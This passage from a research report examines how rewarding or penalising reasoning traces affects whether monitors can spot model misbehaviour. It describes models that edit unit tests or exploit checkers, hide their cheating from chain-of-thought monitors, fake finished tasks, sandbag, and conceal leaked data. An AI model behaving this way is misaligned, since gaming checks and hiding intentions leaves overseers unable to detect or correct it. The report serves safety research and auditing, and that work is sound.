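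When answers can't be checked, step feedback may be the only practical option, but this is also where it has the least evidence behind it. Almost every experiment here relied on known answers to label the steps or measure the result. Uesato and colleagues note that judging steps takes more understanding than judging results. An engineer can measure a chip's power consumption without knowing how to design one, but would need that knowledge to assess each design decision. Model-written labels are cheaper, though Lee and colleagues' results show how much noise in them can matter. It would be wise to test a model's labels against a sample labeled by experts before using them for training.

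Step feedback takes less work in a live conversation, because the user has often found the mistake already and can explain it in one more sentence, with no training. Being told only that an attempt failed can be enough in programming, where the model can work out the cause, but it made no real difference on Yen and colleagues' specialist tasks. So a user who knows that a group of pens costs £2 should tell the model that. Deep Interaction's edits did better than follow-up messages, but both used feedback on the reasoning, so that result favours editing over dialogue and doesn't compare step feedback with outcome feedback.

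## How rewards on reasoning change what it reveals

Developers use reasoning traces to catch models that cheat, as well as to correct mistakes. Rewarding a model based on the text of its trace can make the trace less useful for catching cheating, because the model can earn the reward by changing what it writes while still cheating.

### Why a penalty can favour silence

Take a problem much harder than Ana's but with the same careless checker. Honest work succeeds 30% of the time, and cheating always succeeds. The developer adds a monitor that reads each trace, and the reward becomes:

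reward = task success − penalty

Task success is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is 1 if the monitor sees intended cheating in the trace and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are then:

- **Disclosed cheating:** 1 − 1 = 0
- **Honest work:** 0.3
- **Undisclosed cheating:** 1

Honest work now earns a higher reward than disclosed cheating, as the developer intended, but undisclosed cheating earns the highest reward. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would earn a reward of 1. Training would still make cheating more common, but it wouldn't favour leaving it out of the traces, so a monitor could still find it there.

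The effect can take a while to appear. Suppose that at first the model mostly cheats openly and very rarely cheats without saying so. The table uses invented shares and gives each behaviour's advantage over the average reward.

| Behaviour | Reward | Early share | Early advantage | Later share | Later advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed cheating | 0 | 60% | −0.13 | 20% | −0.50 |
| Undisclosed cheating | 1 | 2% | +0.87 | 37% | +0.50 |
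| Honest work | 0.3 | 38% | +0.17 | 43% | −0.20 |

Honest work earns a reward of 0.3 at both stages. Early on, the average reward is 0.13, so training makes honest work more common. Undisclosed cheating earns much more than honest work but is still too rare to matter. By the later stage, undisclosed cheating has raised the average to 0.50. Honest work is now below average, and training starts to make it rarer. A developer who looked only at the early stage would conclude that the penalty was working.

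A bigger penalty doesn't help if the monitor misses all the undisclosed cheating. If the penalty were 10, disclosed cheating would earn −9, but undisclosed cheating would still earn 1. For honest work to earn more on average than undisclosed cheating, the monitor would have to catch more than 70% of that cheating with a penalty of 1, or more than 7% with a penalty of 10. It might do this by looking at the model's actions.

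Some attempts happen to leave the plan out of the reasoning, and because those attempts get more reward, training makes similar ones more common. The model doesn't have to plan any concealment for this to happen.

### OpenAI's coding experiment

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening at OpenAI. At first, the researchers used traces only to detect cheating by a model in training that was more capable than o3-mini. The model had to add features to a body of code so that it passed all its unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. It found two shortcuts that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them.

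A second model, GPT-4o, acted as the monitor. It caught 95% of these two cheats when it could read the trace as well as the model's actions and outputs, and 60% without the trace. The traces often contained blunt lines such as "Let's hack". The researchers used the monitor's reports to find and fix the flaws in the tasks.

They then tested what happens when the monitor's verdict is part of the reward. They trained a less advanced reasoning model on similar coding tasks and deliberately left it able to edit the tests, though they told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the trace.

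In the first run, the reward depended only on passing the tests. The model cheated more and more as training went on, and its reasoning text described the cheating. By about halfway through, the monitor was detecting almost all of it.

In the second run, the model earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing. As in the example above, disclosed cheating earned 0 and undisclosed cheating earned 1. The model produced more genuine solutions than in the first run and cheated less overall. But it still cheated fairly often, and the share of cheating that the monitor detected fell to nearly zero. Typically, the model reasoned about possible fixes and which files to look at, then changed a test so that it would pass.

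The penalty reduced cheating, but a developer relying on the monitor would have seen none of the cheating that remained. Baker and colleagues knew about it only because they had built tasks in which they could detect cheating without reading the trace, which few real tasks allow.

They also compared the penalty with using the same monitor as a filter. They took the model from the first run, which was trained without the penalty, and discarded any attempt that the monitor flagged, trying up to 32 times for one that passed. Early in training, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the filtered one, with no more cheating among the accepted attempts. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among accepted attempts began to rise quickly in the penalised model but stayed low in the filtered one. But by the middle of training, the unpenalised model often couldn't produce an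 acceptable attempt in 32 tries.

The cheats in this experiment were simple, and a monitor that could see the edited tests would presumably have caught many of them. The model is also old. But the reward gave the model an incentive to leave its cheating out of its reasoning, and a newer model trained on the same reward would have the same incentive.

### Whether the effect spreads to other tasks

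In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (2026), Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues tested whether penalising traces in only a few tasks would limit the damage. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's incorrect scores or the user's mistaken belief. The models were instructed to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured the answer it pointed to. Another model read the traces and penalised any that revealed the leak's influence.

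Each run trained the model on three of four task sets, plus 800 ordinary questions, and then tested it on the fourth. A further test used medical questions in which the user stated a false belief and agreeing with it could cause real harm. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

On the tasks used in training, the models chose the leaked answer almost every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of their traces. The models also kept following the leak on unseen tasks, including the medical ones, and detection stayed near zero even though no traces had been penalised on those tasks.

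The published graphs show the clearest of the four runs, so they are evidence that obfuscation can spread but poor evidence of how often it does. The spread was weaker when Mitrani and colleagues moved the leaked information from a marked section of the prompt, where it had been in training, into the ordinary wording of the question. In the 8-billion-parameter model, obfuscation spread to unseen tasks that involved choosing code or leaked scores, but not to those that involved agreeing with the user's factual mistakes. Both models come from one family, and the reward taught them to exploit leaks as well as not to mention doing so. These results therefore can't be used to estimate a rate for commercial models, but they suggest that a penalty applied only to coding tasks may also affect reasoning traces about medicine.

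Further training may repair this damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained three deliberately degraded models to tie their reasoning traces more closely to their outputs, which recovered most or all of the lost monitorability.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training with a grader that sees only outputs can also make reasoning traces less revealing. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), a monitor flagged only 18% of cheating attempts by models trained on flawed output rewards.

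### Correct steps and stated intentions

The penalty in OpenAI's experiment was a kind of process supervision, because it depended on what the trace contained. Unlike most of the process supervision described so far, it penalized a stated intention rather than mistakes.

Lightman and colleagues expected process supervision to make reasoning easier to understand, because it encourages models to follow a process that people endorse. They also thought it inherently safer than outcome supervision, which can reward a model for reaching a good result in a bad way. They did not test either claim by measuring how step rewards change a model's traces, since they used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions.

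Bowen Baker worked on both that paper and the later coding experiment. He and his colleagues were more guarded in the later work, writing that the traditional case for process supervision looks more complicated once people rely on traces for monitoring.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a response to the coding experiment. He argues that developers should train only on the final output, and never on whatever they use to detect misbehaviour. He thinks training on the detection method teaches the model to obfuscate its thinking where the developer most needs to see it.

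Even grades for correctness are a good reason to worry. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model sees only the text, so it can't tell the reasoning that produced an answer from a plausible account written to justify it. If a model finds "£12" in a leaked answer key and then writes three correct lines of reasoning about pens, a grader that checks those lines would give it full marks.

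But the pressure on the two kinds of text is different. If a grader marks "4 × 3 = £12" wrong, the model can earn the reward by writing "4 × 2 = £8", which also helps it reach the right change. If the grader penalises "I will put 10" while the checker still accepts 10, the model scores best by following the plan without writing it down. Yan and Hewitt cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) in which traces became obfuscated when the reward for the trace conflicted with the reward for the output. Mowshowitz's rule is easy to follow and covers cases where nobody has noticed such a conflict, but it probably overstates the danger of marking arithmetic.

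A grader may mix the two kinds of feedback without anyone intending it. For example, a cheating trace might have three ordinary, true steps and a fourth that is also true: "The checker accepts any number from 5 to 15, so 10 will pass." If the grader marks down only false statements, the trace scores 4 out of 4 with the fourth step and 3 out of 3 without it. These are equal as shares of right steps, so the reward doesn't favour leaving the step out. If the grader also marks down steps that seem improper, the trace scores 3 out of 4 with the fourth step and 3 out of 3 without it. The reward then favours leaving the step out, though by 0.25 rather than by a full penalty of 1.

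This could easily happen with human labels. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark both incorrect and unreasonable steps as negative, and a labeller might well have counted a plan to fool the checker as unreasonable. A reward model trained on such labels would penalise some stated intentions even if its developer thought of it as a tool for checking mathematics.

A direct test would be to reward a model only for correct steps, give it a chance to cheat, and see whether it still admitted to cheating in its reasoning traces. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) did something close to the first part. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts. The reward depended on the answer, whether the model identified the chart type, whether it reconstructed the underlying data table, and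 how closely its reasoning resembled a reference.

GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the reasoning broke down into steps someone could check. The average was 2.41 for the original model when prompted to reason, 3.12 after fine-tuning on reference reasoning, and 4.36 after training with the step rewards. On EvoChart, a set of irregular real-world charts, the share of numbers in the reasoning that didn't match the chart's data fell from 31% in the original model to 18%.

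These gains help someone looking for a misread value. However, the training rewarded the same layout that the ratings favoured, and the reconstructed tables had more errors than the original model's on four of the five datasets reported. The reference-matching reward also measures resemblance to the reference rather than correctness. Most importantly, the model had nothing to hide. Sinha and colleagues show that step rewards can make mistakes easier to check, but they didn't test whether a model trained this way would disclose an intention to cheat.

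Rewards for correct steps don't always make traces clearer, either, as the often incoherent traces from Palandye and colleagues' step-only training show.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, suggest that developers might accept a small loss of monitorability if process supervision dramatically improved how models behave. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) leaves the same possibility open. That exchange would be reasonable if the developer could measure both the improvement and the loss. In the coding experiment, behavior improved moderately, but monitorability was almost entirely lost.

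### What a model tends to write and what it needs to write

A model may disclose its plans because it tends to write down what it is about to do, as people do when they talk to themselves, or because the task is too hard to complete without written working. A penalty affects these two cases differently.

These models need to write out long reasoning because each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and a later layer's results can't return to an earlier layer within the same pass. A model can get round this only by writing something down and reading it back, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the trace. Korbak and colleagues hope that the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, which usually take planning, will need this kind of written reasoning.

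A model that answers 10 because the checker accepts it doesn't need to write out any reasoning. If it does write down its plan, it does so out of habit, and training can remove the habit without making the cheating less successful. Editing a unit test so that it passes is nearly as easy, which may be why disclosure disappeared so completely in the coding experiment. Baker and colleagues expected more complex cheats to be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning.

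Mitrani and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), who observed that obfuscation is less common when misbehaviour requires a written trace. The tasks Mitrani and colleagues used didn't require one, so their results provide little evidence about harder forms of cheating.

In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on restyled reasoning traces can make its later traces less revealing, even when no training example involves a monitor. They gave models a hidden side task alongside the main one and scored monitorability from 0 to 1 by multiplying the share of completed side tasks that the monitor caught by the share of ordinary attempts that it correctly left unflagged. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b scored 0.16 lower than the original model on physics side tasks it could do without written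 reasoning, but only 0.07 lower on those that needed written reasoning. The training involved no reward, but the result fits the idea that training changes a model's tendency to write out its reasoning more than its need to do so.

A model's need to reason in text isn't a complete safeguard, because a trace could contain all the calculations for a harmful task without showing their purpose. Likewise, an accurate trace may let a user correct the arithmetic without revealing why the model chose the method.

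A model's need to write out its reasoning can also shrink. Yong and colleagues cite an estimate by Gould and colleagues (2026) that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has roughly doubled each year. Rewards can contribute to this, since a penalty for long traces may push a model to do more of its reasoning internally. A cheat that requires a page of written reasoning today may require none in a few years, and it would then appear in the trace only if the model tended to disclose it.

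### When users' corrections become training data

A user doesn't change the model's weights by changing "4 × 3 = £12" to "4 × 2 = £8" in one conversation, or by objecting to a plan to fool the checker. The reasoning traces come under pressure only if the developer later trains on the user's edits or objections.

User ratings are the most likely way for training to reward reasoning unintentionally. Suppose two responses both give Ana £12 change. One shows the reasoning "I wasn't sure whether £2 buys one pen or three, so I reread the question", and the other shows a tidy calculation. If users prefer the tidy one 60% of the time, and the preferred response gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4 for identical answers. Training would then make admissions of doubt less common, because the reward applies to the whole response, including the reasoning.

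Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned that users' choices between responses put implicit pressure on the reasoning trace if its contents affect those choices, even when users see only a summary. Korbak and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describe a less direct route. People who can see a trace may rate the answer differently because of it, and a reward model trained on their ratings can pass that preference on even if it is never given a trace. Neither paper says whether any particular product trains on users' ratings or corrections, so users have to check the product's data policy and settings to find out.

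Both papers treat these indirect pressures as probably weaker than a penalty from a monitor, or at least less well understood. Baker and colleagues note one such pressure in their own work, where they repaired only the flaws their monitor found. This could gradually favour cheating that doesn't show in the trace, though they had seen no evidence of it.

Showing users the full trace would let more people notice and report problems. But complaints about embarrassing traces could push a company to train its model to write traces that look safe, so Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation about showing them.

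Edited traces would put more direct pressure on a model if a developer used them for fine-tuning. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can't edit the raw trace, so most edits would come from people running open-weight models or from annotators working for a developer. The model would learn from the answer as well as the edited trace. If an annotator replaces the plan to answer 10 with honest working and corrects the answer to match, the example teaches the model to solve the problem honestly. If the annotator deletes the sentence about the checker but leaves the answer at 10, the example teaches the model to cheat without saying so.

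## Checking whether training has made the reasoning less informative

Developers sometimes unknowingly reward or penalise what a model writes in its traces. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that graders accidentally received traces during the training of models that were later released. To check whether this made the traces less informative, a developer can find out which graders received them, estimate how much the traces changed the rewards, and compare the model's monitorability before and after the affected training.

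### Finding graders that received traces

Large training runs combine tasks from many teams, and any team might pass the whole trace to its grader by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to check for this. The developer takes a finished rollout, changes only the trace, and computes the reward again. The reward should stay the same if it depends only on the answer.

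Suppose that in one rollout, the model solves Ana's pen problem by ordinary reasoning and answers £12. The developer replaces the reasoning with "The checker accepts any number from 5 to 15, so I will put 12" and keeps the answer the same. If the grader is a fixed program, any change in the reward shows that the reasoning text affects the reward.

A grader that is itself a language model may score the same text differently each time, so the developer needs to grade each version repeatedly. Suppose repeat scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a 10-point scale, and that after 20 gradings of each version the averages are 8.1 and 6.4. The standard error of the difference is:

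0.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.16

The gap of 1.7 is more than ten times the standard error, so the grader is almost certainly responding to the trace. A gap of 0.1 could easily be noise, and would need about 450 gradings of each version to reach three standard errors.

The result also depends on how the developer changes the trace. A grader might ignore a harmless rewording but give a lower score for an admission of cheating. Deleting most of the trace could reveal a length penalty, which puts pressure on the trace even if no grader reads it. It makes sense to try several kinds of changes on rollouts from every type of task.

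Someone should also read a random sample of the exact text graders receive. This can uncover a trace that reached a grader without changing its score in the test. Redwood suggests reading 100 inputs. The table shows how likely a sample of that size is to include at least one trace, using exposure rates from real incidents.

| Model | Share of training exposed | Chance of finding a trace in 100 inputs |
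|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (an earlier, smaller error) | under 0.01% | under 1% |

The person reading the inputs must also know that they shouldn't contain reasoning traces. To find very rare exposures, a program would have to search all the inputs. Redwood recommends looking especially closely at the end of training, because it may influence the final model more and because most of the smaller Opus 4.6 error occurred there.

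### Anthropic's exposures

Anthropic disclosed the largest of these exposures in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research, a technical error let the reward system use the traces in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This error was separate from the smaller one in Opus 4.6. Graders had also received traces from Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to prevent this.

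Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the 8% error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors in a couple of weeks. Redwood says its account of what happened inside Anthropic is speculative. Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

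The accidental exposures don't prove that the traces became less informative. Redwood thinks Claude's traces reveal less of its reasoning than those of OpenAI's models, but doubts that the exposures are the main reason. It suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking and its answer, so training on answers also shapes the traces. The exposure test can't detect this effect, because changing the trace of a finished rollout would leave the reward unchanged. It also can't detect habits that a model picked up from training on an earlier model's outputs.

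### Estimating how much traces changed the rewards

OpenAI built a system to detect graded reasoning traces, ran it on past training, and found cases where it had graded them by accident. Redwood reviewed the investigation in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had used the faulty grader on 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of several affected models.

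A developer can measure how much the reasoning traces affect grades by grading the same rollouts with and without them. OpenAI found that a grader given the traces agreed with graders not given them about as often as those graders agreed with each other under slightly different prompts. This rules out a large effect. But if two graders without traces disagree 3% of the time, which Redwood considers plausible, the comparison could miss a further 1% of disagreement caused by the traces.

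Redwood would have liked to see the average difference in reward divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training. For example, if traces changed the reward by 0.02 on average and the standard deviation was 0.4, the result would be 0.05.

Sorting the results by what the traces contain is also useful, because an average can hide a strong effect on a few traces. If a grader takes a full point off the one trace in 1,000 that admits to cheating and nothing off the others, the average changes by only 0.001.

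Small effects can add up over a large training run. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the run, but Redwood guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader received 1.5% of the traces and they changed its score 1% of the time, the number of affected tokens would be:

10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 × 10⁹

Redwood thinks even this small share could be more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly training damages monitorability has used. In its own experiments, OpenAI deliberately used graders that rewarded certain features of traces, such as sounding more confident. The traces didn't change substantially, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than the training of any of the released models. Redwood found this convincing for the features OpenAI tested, but other features might change more easily.

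### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The last stage of the audit is to test the traces themselves. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 13 evaluations for OpenAI that measure how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour. The evaluations use three methods to check the monitor's predictions.

Intervention tests change the model's input and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, researchers add a patient's self-diagnosis to a list of symptoms and see whether the model becomes more likely to give that diagnosis.

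Process tests use problems with only a few known ways to solve them. In one, the model must calculate how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, has to travel to cover 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three valid approaches, each based on relativity. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find evidence of at least one of these approaches in the trace.

Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can identify from the result. For example, a program that passes all the tests in an impossible coding task must have cheated, so the monitor should find signs of cheating.

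The score, called g-mean², is the same product of two rates that Yong and colleagues used for their restyled traces:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases with the behaviour, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it does not flag cases without it. The score is TPR × TNR, so a monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating rollouts and 10 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, and flagging at random half the time scores 0.25.

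Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because training changes how often a model cheats. The monitor in the example is right 85% of the time when the model cheats in half the rollouts. If the model cheats in only 1% of them, the monitor's accuracy rises to about 90% even though the traces are no more revealing, while its g-mean² score stays at 0.72.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it chooses that answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must then account for at least this share of the hinted answers:

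(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

A monitor gets a true positive score of 1 if it flags at least 71% of the runs where the model had the hint and chose the hinted answer. If it flags 50%, it scores 0.50 / 0.71, or about 0.70. Guan and colleagues multiply this score by the square root of the product of two true negative rates, one for runs without the hint and one for runs where the model had the hint but chose another answer. If those rates are 100% and 81%, the final score is 0.70 × 0.9, or about 0.63.

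This scoring is rather lenient. In Guan and colleagues' version of the example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, so the hint causes about 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get the maximum true-positive score.

### Longer traces and reinforcement learning

Monitors generally did better when models wrote longer traces. They also did much better with only the trace than with only the model's actions and answers. One exception to the generally good results was a set of tasks with broken tools, where the model only had to pretend that it had finished. It could do that without any written reasoning, and Guan and colleagues found cases in which the trace contained no sign of the pretense.

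OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also tested early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at different points during reinforcement learning. Average monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through training for Codex Max. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning traces. These were two runs at one company, and the paper warns that much larger runs might still harm monitorability.

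A developer should therefore compare the model before and after training in two ways. Comparing traces of similar length shows whether the same amount of text now reveals less. The developer should also compare traces produced at the same reasoning setting, to see whether users will get shorter traces that leave more out.

The tests also need to be able to detect damage. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained two models about the size of o4-mini to write less informative traces. They rewarded one model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because its traces became much shorter, and it eventually wrote single filler words such as "Weasel".

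They penalised the other model for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking. Only one of the 13 evaluations, the impossible coding tasks, showed a drop, and it was small. Guan and colleagues suggest that accidental pressure on one topic may not spread to others, but they also suspect that the topics seldom came up in training. Mitrani and colleagues found that obfuscation spread to new tasks, so the small drop isn't very reassuring. It does show that an average over all 13 evaluations could easily miss damage to one kind of disclosure.

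### Scores that change with the test

Noise can also look like a loss of monitorability. In the original results for o3, the monitorability score for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, fell late in training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced this fall to chance. By then the intervention was having almost no effect, but random variation made it look as if the model was still sandbagging on some questions, so the monitor was marked down for missing sandbagging that wasn't there.

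The revised analysis uses 18 of the 30 samples from each version of a question to decide whether the intervention had a real effect, and the other 12 to calculate the score. It no longer reports a sandbagging score for the later part of training, because too few questions qualify under this method.

The published results for GPT-5.4 Thinking show how much a score can depend on the evaluation. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* reported monitorability near 100% on agentic misalignment tests, a substantial improvement on GPT-5 Thinking, but worse results on impossible tasks. The April update reversed both findings. The new way of splitting samples applies only to intervention tests, and these were outcome-property tests, so something else must have changed.

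When OpenAI's researchers read the disputed traces, they concluded that much of the apparent decline came from faults in the tests. In one test, traces openly discussed personal details from the user's stored memories, but the grader judged that the final answer hadn't changed, so the monitor's correct observation counted as a false alarm. OpenAI decided to drop that test and another until it had fixed them. In the updated card, GPT-5.4 Thinking ranks somewhat below GPT-5 Thinking and slightly above GPT-5.2 Thinking overall.

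The decline in GPT-6 Astra looks more serious. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's traces are less monitorable than those of GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. Most of the gap comes from shorter traces, including empty or nearly empty ones, that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. But in two evaluations, even Astra's long traces were less monitorable. In one of these, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, while the trace gave what looked like independent reasons.

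Astra did better than Sol when monitors could see only its actions, but a higher score doesn't always mean a model is more open. In one task that involved leaking confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it hid the figures in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces. If that's right, monitorability can fall substantially even when traces aren't graded, so a fall doesn't prove that a grader caused it. To find the cause, a developer would ideally repeat the training without exposing the traces to graders.

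### Whether a model can control its trace

Controllability, a separate measure from monitorability, is a model's ability to shape its trace when instructed to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a set of more than 13,000 tasks that combine ordinary questions with instructions for the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction. Thirteen models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, and their traces often included statements that they were failing to do so.

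Newer models are much better at this. The table gives results from OpenAI's system cards, which use different trace lengths.

| Model | Trace length | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

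The first two rows aren't directly comparable with the rest, because ten thousand characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens and longer traces are harder to control. The rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra is still striking. In one example, OpenAI asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models not to think about the question in their traces. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace, then answered correctly.

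A low score is mildly reassuring, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase letters may also struggle to hide a plan. But it doesn't prove that the traces are informative, since rewards can remove admissions of cheating even if the model never tries to hide them. GPT-5.4 Thinking had one of the lowest scores, yet was one of the models whose traces reached a grader.

Controllability and monitorability could fall together. In one open-weight model, controllability dropped more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. If a grader had also penalised admissions during that run, the traces could have become less informative as well.

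A high score doesn't show that a model is hiding anything either, because following an instruction to write about a desk is different from choosing to conceal a plan.

### What unchanged scores can miss

OpenAI concluded that its accidental grading was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Besides the comparison of graders, its main evidence was that monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Without a repeat, a constant score is harder to interpret, because monitorability rose early in the two runs that Guan and colleagues studied, and the grading could in principle have prevented a similar rise.

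Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI and said that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It still worried about rare disclosures. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the rollouts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those, the model might learn to stop mentioning its goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The comparison of graders would be too coarse to detect this, and the monitorability score wouldn't change.

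The faulty grader scored 1.5% of rollouts, so the share with a penalised disclosure would be:

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

The product is 0.000015, or 15 rollouts in a million. The review gives it as 0.00015, which is ten times too high. In a run of 10 million rollouts, the correct figure would mean 150 penalised disclosures instead of 1,500. That makes the scenario less likely but doesn't rule it out, since nobody has measured how many penalties it takes to suppress such a rare statement.

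Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training made these models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other worrying things. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the reasoning traces would usually still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that a model had bad goals, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

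How convincing the evidence is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Its staff said, for example, that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but couldn't share why. Redwood judged the company's case very reasonable if the missing details would support it, but not at all convincing to a reader who assumes OpenAI reported selectively.

A developer could look for rare disclosures directly, using a copy of the model saved before the affected training. If worrying goals appear in 0.1% of that copy's traces, a sample of 10,000 should include about ten traces with such goals. Finding none in 10,000 traces from the later model, on the same prompts, would be strong evidence of a change. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would also flag about 100 traces without such goals in each sample, so people would have to read the flagged traces. They would then have to work out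 whether training had removed the goals or only the sentences that mentioned them.

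## Giving step feedback while keeping the reasoning informative

An audit finds damage to a model's reasoning traces only after training has caused it. To prevent the damage, a developer has to decide before training which text a grader may score and by what criteria. The table lists the main policies.

| Policy | Feedback given up | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the trace ungraded | Every mark on a step in the trace | Rewards for answers, length penalties and fine-tuning can still change the trace |
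| Grade steps only for correctness | Marks on plans and intentions | The grader may mark down admissions along with mistakes |
| Grade a solution in the answer and leave the trace alone | Marks on mistakes that appear only in the trace | The solution may not match the trace, and its grades can affect the trace |
| Reward the trace for being informative | None directly, but the reward doesn't identify mistakes | The trace may predict the answer without explaining it |

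To grade a solution's steps without grading the reasoning trace, the developer has the model reason in the trace first, then write out the steps in its answer to the user. The developer shows the grader only those written steps.

### The case for leaving traces ungraded

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 model, explained this policy. OpenAI wanted to be able to read traces for signs that a model was manipulating its user. It argued that this required the model to "have freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so OpenAI couldn't train policy compliance or user preferences onto the trace.

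The 2024 statement doesn't mention grading arithmetic, but OpenAI's current policy is broader. In May 2026, after accidentally grading reasoning traces, OpenAI said it still aimed to avoid grading them during reinforcement learning because it expected enough pressure on them to reduce monitorability.

This policy allows other kinds of training on traces. OpenAI also taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and found evidence that this made the model harder to misuse. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI taught them, but a developer could use example traces that no grader scores. These examples would still influence what the model writes.

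Anthropic's policy is less clear. It described its largest exposure of reasoning traces to the reward as an accident, which implies that it now intends to keep the two separate, though Redwood Research doubts that this was always settled policy. Google DeepMind staff helped write Korbak and colleagues' paper on preserving monitorability, but that doesn't commit the company to a training policy.

### The case against relying on it

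Leaving traces ungraded gives up useful supervision, especially on problems the model never solves. It also doesn't guarantee informative traces. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted the right answer or any negative number. The prompt hinted at the flaw, and the reward depended only on the answer. By the end of training, the model was cheating in 99% of its attempts while its traces looked like honest work. A monitor that read the traces classified only 32% of the attempts correctly.

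Developers also shorten traces to save money, and they fine-tune models on new documents. Either practice can make traces less informative. Anwar and colleagues therefore argue that avoiding grades on traces may not be enough to keep the traces informative.

### How grades on the answer reach the trace

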